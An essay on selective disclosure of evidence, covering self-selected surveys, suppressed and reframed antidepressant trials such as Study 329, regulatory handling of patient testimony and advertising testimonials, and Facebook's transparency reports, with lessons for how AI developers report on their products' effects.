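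People who choose to answer a survey may also answer it inaccurately. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the makers of a large Covid-19 survey to critics who had used Meng's method, points out that ρ is hard to interpret when people also misreport. A survey on time saved with AI could have both problems, because respondents can misjudge their own speed. The programmers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

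### Reasons to trust a sender anyway

Evidence that a developer selects can still be worth believing, most obviously when it is bad news about the developer's own product. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of being unfavourable if the product is harmful and a 20% chance if it is good, and the developer publishes only one unfavourable study in ten. The chance that a given study is both unfavourable and published is then 8% if the product is harmful and 2% if it is good. The ratio is 4, the same as if the developer published everything. Favourable results lose much of their weight when a developer selects them, but unfavourable ones keep theirs as long as the developer's willingness to publish doesn't depend on whether the product is harmful. By the same reasoning, a critic of AI companies who looks for harm and reports finding none deserves extra credit.

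But some bad news hurts the sender less than it seems to. In the apple example, when 30% of sellers haven't counted, buyers value an unlabelled box at about 35 apples. A seller with 40 will say so, even though the average is 50, because buyers would otherwise assume the box held fewer. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania could be an example, if newspaper stories had led readers to expect a higher rate.

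Ordinary companies often disclose bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in managers' earnings forecasts, though simpler models of disclosure would rule them out. They attribute this to differences in disclosure costs between firms, so a company can publish a disappointing forecast without being unusually candid.

In the model of *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), people release dated bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of how things stand now. A developer that reports the failures of a model it has already replaced loses little, so a reader should also check whether the finding applies to the model on sale.

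Results that outsiders can check also deserve more trust. Anthropic releases data on which occupations use Claude, and Yin and Ogut used them to test a published estimate by Massenkoff and McCrory, who had weighted each occupation's exposure to AI by its share of Claude conversations. When Yin and Ogut weighted by workforce share instead, the association between exposure and projected job growth shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. A company that expected its findings to fail such tests would be less likely to release the data. But outsiders can check only what the company releases.

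Reputation gives some protection against outright lies. A developer caught inventing quotes would lose far more than any quote is worth, so readers can reasonably assume that published quotes come from real users. But a company that publishes only the best of five studies hasn't said anything false, and it will be punished only if someone finds out about the other four. Suppose publishing an unfavourable study would cost a company $100 million, and hiding it would cost $200 million if a journalist found out. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%. Leaks about AI companies do happen, but probably not for half of all unwelcome findings.

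Comparisons over time are perhaps the best use of self-selected data. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), which examined a very large Covid-19 survey, concluded that such surveys can mislead about overall rates and still help reveal relative patterns. In the survey of 80,000, suppose the true share of positive users rises from 60% to 66% and the response rates stay the same. The reported share then rises from 69% to 74%, which is still too high but shows the right direction and nearly the right size of change.

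Suppose instead that the true share stays at 60%, and the response rate among positive users rises from 0.45% to 0.57%, perhaps because the company moved the invitation to a page that its keenest users visit. The reported share also rises to 74%. A reader who sees only the published percentages can't tell which case occurred. Separate response rates for positive users and everyone else would help, but the company can publish only the overall rate because it doesn't know the views of people who didn't answer. AI companies' users also change quickly. Yin and Ogut note that Anthropic changed its prices at least twice and greatly increased its number of business customers during the period they studied.

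A company can make a trend appear by choosing where its data begins. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this in finance, where investors don't know how long a fund manager has been trading, so the manager can leave out the bad early years and present a shorter record. If an AI developer's monthly measurements show loneliness among its users rising for sixteen months and then falling for eight, the developer can publish only the last eight. Readers will then see a real decline but not the rise before it.

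## What did drug regulation learn from trial results that companies selected?

Outsiders can get a list of the studies that each company ran on a new drug in the United States, but they have no such list for AI. A company that wants approval for a drug has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about its trials in advance and report the results even if the drug failed. Researchers can therefore compare the trials that companies ran with the ones that doctors could read about.

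### The regulator's files and the journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. Before a trial, the company files a protocol with the FDA that sets out the main outcome and the method of analysis. Afterwards it submits the results with the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the company's analysis. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues looked for a journal article on each trial, and if they couldn't find one they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

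The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome, and journals published 37 of them. The FDA judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

A doctor who had read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) with positive results. The FDA had judged 51% of the trials in its files positive. Reading the articles more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because 11 of the 48 articles reporting positive results described trials that the FDA hadn't judged positive, and nine of those 11 left out the main outcome.

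Turner and colleagues also calculated the drugs' effect sizes, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The trials that reached a journal had an average effect of 0.37 by the FDA's figures, which suggests that a little over half of the gap came from missing trials and the rest from how the articles described the published trials.

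When Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, all 12 drugs still beat placebo. Selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit, so a reader who assumed that antidepressants did nothing would also have been wrong. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld trials or journals had rejected them.

The FDA's files have gaps too, at least for outsiders. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* analyzed six antidepressants using FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not significantly beaten placebo. Four of these averages were available on a manufacturer's website. The files also leave out any trial that a company ran after approval.

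Antidepressants are the best-documented case of selective reporting, but *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2010 review, found examples for 40 medical conditions.

### How Study 329 became a success

Between 1994 and 1997, the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) enrolled 275 depressed adolescents in Study 329, a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil). It randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 journal article called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (quoted in Doshi 2015, BMJ).

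*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data following the company's original protocol. The protocol had two main outcomes, both based on a depression scale from 0 to 52, and treated a difference of 4 points as large enough to matter. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo, and the difference of 1.6 points was not statistically significant. Neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the other drug in the trial, did significantly better than placebo on any other outcome in the protocol.

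Le Noury and colleagues confirmed the effectiveness results in the company's internal report. But the 2001 article highlighted four outcomes that weren't in the protocol, the only ones it reported as significant. According to the internal report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan that the company wrote about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan but never received any.

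The internal report compared the groups on 28 outcomes. If a company tests a drug that does nothing on 28 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one significant result in the drug's favour is about 50%. Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was probably lower, but reporting only the favourable outcomes creates the same problem as publishing only the best of five studies.

The harms are harder to count. The 2001 article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. The company's internal report listed seven and one. Le Noury and colleagues, who included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, found 11 and two. The company had mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a label that few doctors would read as a suicide attempt. The information came from patients' own accounts, given when doctors asked whether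 they felt different since starting the treatment, and even honest answers could be lost in a vague category.

Le Noury and colleagues also checked the original forms for 93 of the patients and found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from GSK's listings. GSK had made about 77,000 pages available, but only through a remote desktop so slow that, in effect, one person had to do all the reading.

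Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their reanalysis. Doubts about the 2001 article had brought some of them together, and other reasonable choices would change their count of suicidal events. To limit bias, they classified the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and they made their data available to others. GSK denied that the 2001 article was misleading and said it reflected the investigators' "honestly-held views".

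In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud over its paroxetine data, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. GSK has since had to post the results of all its trials online. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used these results to analyse every paroxetine trial that the company had sponsored. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting the drug for adolescents.

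The article is still in the journal, which added an expression of concern only in 2025. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). Other papers had cited the article more than 450 times by 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

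### Outcomes that changed after the fact

Study 329 dates from the 1990s, when few people checked articles against protocols. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether leading journals had improved. They took all 67 trials that five of the most influential medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with the protocol or public registration from before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

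The articles on 58 of the 67 trials broke those guidelines. Across all 67 trials, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying they were new.

The figure of 58 out of 67 probably makes medical research sound worse than it is. An article counted towards the 58 if it left out a single secondary outcome, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes made the treatment look better. They cite an earlier review which found that the switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers had been able to check. Researchers may also change an outcome if they declare it, as Goldacre and colleagues did when they added two outcomes that weren't in their own protocol.

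The journals' reaction was arguably more worrying than the errors. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Articles in the *New England Journal* correctly reported 27 of 28 planned main outcomes, so the journal had less to correct on the outcomes that matter most, but the articles left out more than half of the secondary outcomes.

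A protocol does little good if nobody compares it with the article. The COMPare team spent between one and seven hours on each comparison, which is little work compared with running a trial, yet the journals hadn't done it.

### Registration rules and how well companies follow them

The American government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% in five months. The journals had no legal power over drug companies, but the companies wanted to publish in them.

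A registered trial could still go unpublished, so in 2007 Congress also required sponsors to report results. Sponsors must post a summary on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not a journal accepts the study. The detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. European Union law also requires sponsors to register drug trials and post summaries of the results.

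The American law exempts most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the exempt types, which include early safety trials, studies of behavioural treatments and studies that only observe patients.

Even where the law requires sponsors to post results, many don't. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of the trials it considers highly likely to be covered by the law, and that are past their deadline, have no results on the registry. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, blamed companies for "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The estimate doesn't establish that, because some of the late trials had public funding and nobody outside the trials knows what the missing results are. But some researchers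 do seem to avoid disclosure on purpose. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some left finished trials marked as "ongoing" indefinitely.

Universities also fail to report some trial results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found that five years after they ended, 19% had published no results, not even a poster. Only 46% had posted a summary on the registry, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials that American rules required to post one. The paper concludes that a legal duty seems to help even without fines. That is plausible, although the trials under a legal duty may also have had more staff to do the paperwork.

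The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, from a society for regulatory professionals. By 2022 the fines it could have collected came to more than $5 billion. It has mostly sent letters instead, and Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the latest went to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex in October. The FDA doesn't publicly track who complies, so researchers at Oxford built a website that does, Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*

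### Did the rules change what doctors read?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Judged positive by the FDA | 38 | 15 |
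| Positive trials published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Other trials published as what they were | 3 | 7 |
| Other trials published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Other trials not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect size, FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The FDA judged about half of the companies' trials positive in both periods, but doctors could read about more of the newer drugs' failed trials. Positive results made up 94% of the published trials of the older drugs and about 70% for the newer ones.

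Five of the six missing trials concerned one drug, vilazodone. Journals had published two trials of it, both positive, while the FDA's files held seven, five of them negative. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the files. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, this gap almost disappeared, both for vilazodone and for the four drugs together. This is only partly reassuring, because the FDA decides which doses to approve partly by looking at which trials succeeded.

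Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published in some form, while six of the other eight were never published. This fits the idea that registration makes it harder for a company to leave a trial unpublished. But journals required registration, so companies may have registered the trials because they already planned to publish them.

Turner and colleagues think that the new rules played a major role, but they also suggest that much of the improvement might have happened anyway. Antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and much bad publicity, and companies may have behaved better under that scrutiny. The 2022 study also covers only four drugs and looks only at whether they worked. It doesn't examine whether companies have become more open about side effects, a problem that Study 329 suggests may be harder to fix.

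Authors can also report a trial's main outcome honestly and still present it favourably. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Journals published 15 of the negative trials with the main outcome reported as negative, but five of the abstracts still concluded that the treatment worked.

Registration also leaves the design of the trial to the company. In Study 329, patients on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in the company's earlier trials on adults. Le Noury and colleagues considered the dose high for adolescents. A high dose of the rival drug would tend to make paroxetine look easier to tolerate, and about a third of the imipramine patients dropped out because of side effects. The protocol set the dose range in advance, so even perfect registration would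 not have prevented this.

### What carries over to AI

Some studies of AI are close enough to clinical trials to follow the same rules. METR's experiment with programmers had a start date, random assignment and a main outcome, the time each task took. Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 users also had a start date and a set of core questions. A developer could give its questions and scoring rules to an outside body before the first interview. Readers would then know whether Anthropic decided to count a score of 5 out of 7 as a positive view of AI before or after it saw how many people scored 5.

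The lesson about "emotional lability" may be the most useful one for usage reports. GSK had recorded most of the suicidal events, but readers didn't notice them because the company had put them in that category. A developer's classifier also turns private distress into a label such as "relationship advice", and an outsider who sees only the totals can't tell what the label covers. Le Noury and colleagues could go back to the patients' forms, but the outside groups that studied Claude conversations in 2026 couldn't read the conversations.

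Chat logs are harder to share than trial records. GSK removed patients' identities from its forms, but people often describe their lives in chats in enough detail for a neighbour to recognise them. Outside checkers would probably have to work on the developer's system, as Le Noury and colleagues did on GSK's, and face similar delays.

Other parts of the drug model fit AI badly. A drug company registers a trial before the patients take the drug, so it can't know the result. An AI developer already has its logs, so it could find a flattering statistic in them before registering the question. Registering an analysis of past logs therefore means little unless someone else controls access to them. Registering an analysis of future conversations would be more convincing, though the developer could still guess the result from earlier ones.

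AI products also change faster than drugs. Paroxetine was the same substance in 2015 as in 1994, so a reanalysis that came 14 years after the article still mattered to people taking it. The models in METR's first experiment were out of date within about a year. If the American rule applied to AI, a developer could wait a year after a study ended to post its results, which would often describe a model it had already replaced. A shorter deadline would help with quick studies, but not with questions such as whether chatbots make people lonelier, which might take years to answer. Researchers could perhaps study access to a product such as ChatGPT, whichever model it runs on. The results would then reflect how people use the product, but wouldn't show which version caused them.

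Antidepressant trials also benefit from an agreed, if imperfect, way of measuring depression. Before Study 329 began, the company had committed to a scale and to a 4-point difference on it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such endpoint, because people use it for tax returns, recipes and grief. A developer could register fifty reasonable measures of social impact and then publicise only the four that came out well. The COMPare trials had an average of 12 planned secondary outcomes each, and nearly half of these went unreported. Registration would work better for narrow claims. If OpenAI wants to claim that ChatGPT saves office workers 40 minutes a day, or another company wants to claim that its AI tutor raises maths scores, the company can state in advance what it will measure and what result would count as failure.

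The largest difference between drugs and AI is that drug companies had to give the FDA their trial files before they could sell a drug. Turner and colleagues could find the failed trials without leaks or whistleblowers because the FDA already had the records. Chatbots don't need approval before release, so developers never have to hand over everything they have found.

Most of AI's effects on society also appear after release, a stage that the FDA's own files don't cover for drugs. Regulators can still get results from that stage. The FDA often asks for further studies when it approves a drug, and RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported in July 2026 that companies had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and published the vast majority of the results. That seems better than the record for registered trials as a whole, perhaps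 because the FDA knew exactly which studies to expect.

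## How do regulators treat testimonials from patients and customers?

The FDA considers more than trial data when it judges a drug. For difficult applications, it often convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who hold a public hearing and then vote, although the agency can overrule them. Patients and their families can speak at the hearing, and nearly every committee includes a patient representative and a consumer representative.

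### Speakers with ties to drug companies

*Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (Khabsa, Semaan and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on how many of these representatives have a conflict of interest. In one study, 30% of 103 patients and advocates who spoke at hearings on cancer drugs disclosed a financial tie, usually because a company had paid for their travel or funded their organisation. None of the speakers who opposed approval reported a tie to the drug's maker.

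Another study, led by Matthew McCoy, covered 112 appearances at hearings on painkillers and anaesthetics. At least a quarter of the speakers had a conflict of interest, which some hadn't disclosed. Penn LDI's *Conflict of Interest Among Public Speakers at FDA Advisory Committees* reports that 68% of all speakers supported approval, compared with 86% of those with conflicts. It adds that speakers who disclosed a conflict were "six times more likely" to support approval, but the study's figure of 6.07 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities, and it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 28.6.

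These figures imply that removing everyone with a known tie would have lowered support only from 68% to about 62%. Self-selection probably matters more than money, since a patient for whom a drug did nothing has little reason to travel to a hearing about it. A tie doesn't prove bias, because a company choosing a patient to fly to Washington will naturally pick one who already likes the drug.

Committee members can have ties to drug companies as well. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group funded by drug companies, and at 11% the funders included the maker of the drug under review. Both figures are probably too low, because Kanter and Mankowitz counted a group as unfunded if they couldn't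 find its donors.

The ties don't always favour approval. In an earlier study that Khabsa and colleagues include, 61 of 315 appearances by representatives involved a conflict of interest. Only seven of these involved the maker of the drug under discussion, while 28 involved a direct competitor, which might have preferred a rejection.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles lack the protein dystrophin, so they lose the ability to walk while young and usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2015 the company Sarepta asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen, which makes muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with a suitable mutation. The FDA had not yet approved any drug for the disease.

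Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys. For 24 weeks, eight received the drug and four a placebo, and after that all 12 received the drug and their families knew it. The drug showed no effect on the main physical measure, which was how far a boy could walk in six minutes.

A 2013 journal article on the eteplirsen trial nevertheless reported a large rise in dystrophin. When three pathologists re-read the stored images without knowing which sample was which, the results were far less favourable. By then, according to Ellis Unger, the FDA official who oversaw the review, the article and a press release had "raised wildly unrealistic expectations" among families. Unger also believed that these expectations led Sarepta to declare a new placebo-controlled trial unfeasible (Borio, 2016, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). The company's publicity probably shaped some of the testimony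 the FDA later heard, and it also made better evidence harder to get.

More than 50 people registered to speak at the April 2016 hearing on eteplirsen, and Unger received 2,792 emails urging approval. Patients, parents and doctors insisted that the drug kept boys walking long after they would normally need wheelchairs, according to Medical Xpress' *FDA panel votes against approval of eteplirsen for DMD* (2016).

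The families could see that a boy was still walking, but not how he would have done without eteplirsen. Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, gives a reason to doubt that the drug kept the boys walking. Nine boys in the trial could still walk after 180 weeks and had a muscle biopsy. Of the five who had best kept their walking distance, two had the highest dystrophin levels, but three had almost none. If eteplirsen works by producing dystrophin, those three probably did well for some other reason, which their parents could not have known.

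The committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the trial's clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. It also voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases. For accelerated approval, a drug needs to change only a biological marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must study the drug further after approval. The two patient representatives and the consumer representative voted for accelerated approval, and the other ten members voted 7–3 against it.

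Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, wanted to approve eteplirsen anyway. The agency asked Sarepta for biopsies from a second trial, which showed that after 48 weeks dystrophin had risen by about 0.3% of the normal level. Experts had suggested that patients would need about 10%. Unger appealed against approving the drug, which he called "a scientifically elegant placebo".

Woodcock replied that nobody had established a minimum useful level, and that more uncertainty was acceptable for a fatal childhood disease with no approved treatment. She had some outside support. *Academic DMD Experts Criticize ‘Errors’ in FDA Ad Com Briefing Documents* (Brennan, 2016) reports that more than 35 medical professors and experts had complained of errors in the FDA's briefing documents. The FDA granted accelerated approval on 19 September 2016, over the review team's objections, according to Pink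 Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

It is unclear how much the testimony mattered. Woodcock's official reason for approving the drug was the dystrophin result, and she told an internal inquiry that she had leaned towards approval as early as 2014. But Unger and another reviewer told the same inquiry that she seemed focused on pressure from patient groups and Congress. The review team had met such groups between six and twelve times at her direction.

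The evidence since then hasn't settled whether eteplirsen works. According to BioPharma Dive (2025), the FDA required Sarepta to test only whether higher doses help more, not whether the drug slows the disease. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that the agency approved two related drugs on the same kind of dystrophin evidence in 2019 and 2021. In 2025 both missed the main goal of their follow-up trial, which measured how fast patients could climb four stairs. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs despite missed confirmatory trial* gives the difference as 0.05 steps per second. If the drugs did nothing, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 31% of the time. In 2026 the FDA agreed to consider both drugs for full approval.

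The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (October 2026) profiles a man receiving eteplirsen, and its headline describes him as "bucking the odds". He may well owe his health to the drug. But reporters are less likely to profile a patient who took it and declined at the usual pace, so his story can't show how other patients on the drug did.

### What matters to patients, and whether a drug provides it

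In 2012 Congress told the FDA to seek patients' views while companies are developing drugs. The same law encouraged flexibility on accelerated approval but left the standard of evidence unchanged. The FDA later began a series of four guidance documents on how to collect those views. The first, *Patient-Focused Drug Development: Collecting Comprehensive and Representative Input* (2020), covers whom to ask. It advises researchers to define the population they want to learn about and then choose a sampling method that suits the question. Hearings involve neither step, because the speakers are whoever chooses to come.

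The guidance concerns what the FDA calls patient experience data, which includes symptoms, the effect of a disease on daily life and experience with treatments, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues first of four draft guidances*. The rest of the series covers which questions to ask, which outcomes a trial should measure and how to turn those outcomes into an endpoint, according to RAPS's *Patient-Focused Drug Development*.

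Patients therefore have a say in what a trial should measure, and the trial then tests whether the drug improves it. If a representative sample of Duchenne families said that climbing stairs unaided mattered more than walking a long way, a company could make stair climbing its main measure, but the families' answers wouldn't show that eteplirsen helps anyone climb stairs. Patients also know best what risks they would accept for a given benefit. When a committee member asked in 2016 how to use the families' testimony, Woodcock said the community's views counted "more on the benefit and the risk".

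Patients' own reports are often the best available measure of pain. Even then, regulators want to compare reports from patients who received the drug with reports from similar patients who didn't.

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews are better suited to choosing what to measure than to estimating benefits. A researcher can learn from them that Claude users care about errors or about evenings with their families, and then test whether AI affects those things. The sample still matters, because people who gave up on chatbots might have named different concerns.

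### Customer stories in advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising in the United States. Under its Endorsement Guides, an advertisement in which a customer describes a result usually implies that other buyers can expect something similar. If the company can't support that, it should clearly state what customers generally achieve. Many advertisers used to add a line such as "results not typical" instead. The FTC commissioned research on how consumers understood these disclaimers before it revised the Guides in 2009.

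The gym with the weight-loss poster would have to add how much its members generally lose.

The Guides also restrict how a company edits and uses an endorsement. According to *General considerations* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, an advertiser may paraphrase a customer but may not distort the customer's opinion, and quotation marks imply the exact words. In an example about an expert, a manufacturer that changes its paint must ask a contractor who praised the old version whether he would use the new one. If an advertisement presents an ordinary customer as a user of the product, the company needs good reason to believe that the customer still uses it. Companies must also disclose payments and other ties that the audience wouldn't expect.

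In one example in the Guides, a drug company hires a dermatologist to call its acne treatment "clinically proven." The company shows her a sound study but withholds a larger, better one that found no significant improvement. The company is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist is not, because she had no reason to know about the larger study.

The Guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive advertising. Its 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials has the force of law, and a court can impose up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The rule bans fake testimonials, paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative, and reviews by company insiders who hide their connection.

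The rule bans only some ways of suppressing negative reviews. A company may not use groundless legal threats to get a review removed, or imply that its site shows most or all of the reviews it received if it has hidden some for being negative. But it can still put its three best reviews in an advertisement.

### An AI user's story, in an advertisement and in a report

If Anthropic ran an advertisement quoting the freelancer who credits Claude with a diagnosis after nine years, the freelancer would have to be a real user, and Anthropic would have to disclose any payment. Many readers would conclude that Claude often finds what doctors miss, so Anthropic would need evidence of that or would have to state how often it happens. It probably couldn't do either, because chat logs don't record whether a diagnosis turned out to be right.

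Other interview quotes would raise different problems in an advertisement for Claude. Anthropic removed the names of competitors' products, so readers would probably credit Claude with what a competitor's product did. The 2024 rule bans testimonials that misrepresent whether the person used the product. Anthropic also cut a clause from the Indian lawyer's quote without marking the cut, which would be a minor problem.

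But Anthropic published these quotes in a research article, and the 2024 rule defines a consumer testimonial as "an advertising or promotional message". The FTC could argue that a flattering article on a company's own website is promotional. Anthropic could answer that it was reporting research and quoted unhappy users too. Anthropic would probably have the stronger argument unless it copied the quotes into sales material. A report that a developer sends to legislators is even less like advertising.

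Choosing a few quotes from 80,508 interviews also does not count as suppressing reviews, because the rule's definition of a review covers only what customers submit for publication on a review site or platform. The rule seems aimed at ordinary review fraud. The FTC's template for warning letters gives the example of a company paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

The acne example applies to AI more directly. If OpenAI advertised that ChatGPT saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day while withholding a larger and better study that found no saving, the advertisement would be deceptive. If OpenAI withheld the study and made no claim, neither the Guides nor the rule would apply, whereas a drug company would have to report a comparable trial whether or not it made a claim. Most of the selective disclosure that people suspect of AI developers is of this second kind, where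 a company says nothing about a subject.

These rules also don't cover a campaign group that publishes stories of chatbot harm if it isn't selling anything, but they would apply to a developer that used the same stories to advertise against a rival. Stories can also reach officials through public consultations. *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, a study of comments on the FDA's plans for AI medical devices, recommends asking everyone who comments to state their interests. That would take little effort and work equally well for developers and their critics.

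### The people whom statistics miss

Discounting testimony can leave some people with no way of being heard. Eteplirsen, for example, could treat only about 600 to 1,300 people in the United States, too few for a large trial. Woodcock told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to rejecting one that works, a mistake that mostly harms patients. She also criticised the reviewers for playing down what the patients' advocates said. AI users with rare problems are in a similar position, since usage reports drop small clusters of conversations. If their testimony is set aside until a prevalence figure is available, it may never be considered.

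This is a good reason for regulators to investigate based on a few credible stories. If ten people report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their medicine, a regulator shouldn't need to know what percentage of users were affected before asking the developer to search its logs.

Patients' stories are weaker evidence about other patients than about the people telling them. A hearing misses some people, including families who couldn't afford the trip and families whose sons got worse on the drug and who saw no point in going. A representative sample gives these families the same chance of being heard as it gives an experienced advocate. The doctors in Study 329 learned of suicidal behaviour by asking every patient the same question.

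Misplaced trust in testimony can also harm patients. Unger's appeal describes a heart operation from the 1990s in which surgeons used a laser to make channels through the heart muscle of people with severe angina and no other options. Patients reported much less pain and lasted longer on a treadmill, and these improvements sometimes persisted for more than a year. Thousands of people had the operation. When researchers compared it with a sham procedure, they found that it didn't work. In the first 30 days, 6.8% of the patients who had the operation died, compared with 0.8% of those who didn't.

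## What did platform transparency reports leave out?

Advertising rules can stop a company from making claims it can't support, but they are little help when a company's accurate statistics give readers the wrong idea. Social media companies have for years published statistics about their own services in transparency reports. Journalists, researchers and courts have discovered some of what the companies left out.

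### Facebook's most viewed posts

Outsiders used to judge what was popular on Facebook mainly with CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that counted engagement (likes, comments and shares) on public posts. Engadget noted that conservative outlets and commentators such as Newsmax, Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino commonly ranked highest by that measure.

Facebook objected that people see many posts without reacting to them. According to Zuckerman (2021), in *What content is popular on Facebook?*, Facebook's John Hegeman conceded on Twitter that the journalist Kevin Roose had drawn reasonable conclusions from the engagement data. Hegeman believed figures on what people saw would support a different conclusion, but he couldn't share them.

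In August 2021 Facebook began publishing some of those figures. Its Widely Viewed Content Report ranked the web domains, links, pages and posts that the most Americans saw in their feeds from April to June. *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (Stepanov, 2021) reported that fewer than 13% of views were of posts with links, and that the most-viewed news sites accounted for only 0.31% of all views. Many of the top pages shared content about pets, cooking and family.

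Views and engagement are both legitimate measures. Suppose 50 million people scroll past a recipe and 5,000 of them comment, while 5 million people see a post about immigration and 500,000 comment. The recipe ranks higher by views, and the immigration post ranks higher by engagement. Views are the better measure of what Americans saw, and engagement is the better measure of what they argued about. Facebook had a good reason to publish views, since nobody else could count them, but views also made it look better than engagement did.

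Facebook ranked content by its number of viewers. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that a person who views the same content every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. A site whose links people saw every day could therefore tie with a site whose link they saw once in three months.

The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) tested how much it mattered that Facebook measured popularity by number of viewers, using software that recorded the feeds of 1,315 Facebook users. Links to NPR, the public radio network, reached 694 of them, and links to the fundraising site GoFundMe reached 668, so the two were about equally popular by Facebook's method. But NPR's links appeared 21,923 times, or about 32 times per viewer, while GoFundMe's appeared at most 3,856 times, or fewer than six per viewer. When The Markup ranked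 sites by total appearances, the conservative site The Daily Wire rose from 144th to 9th and the Western Journal from 209th to 13th.

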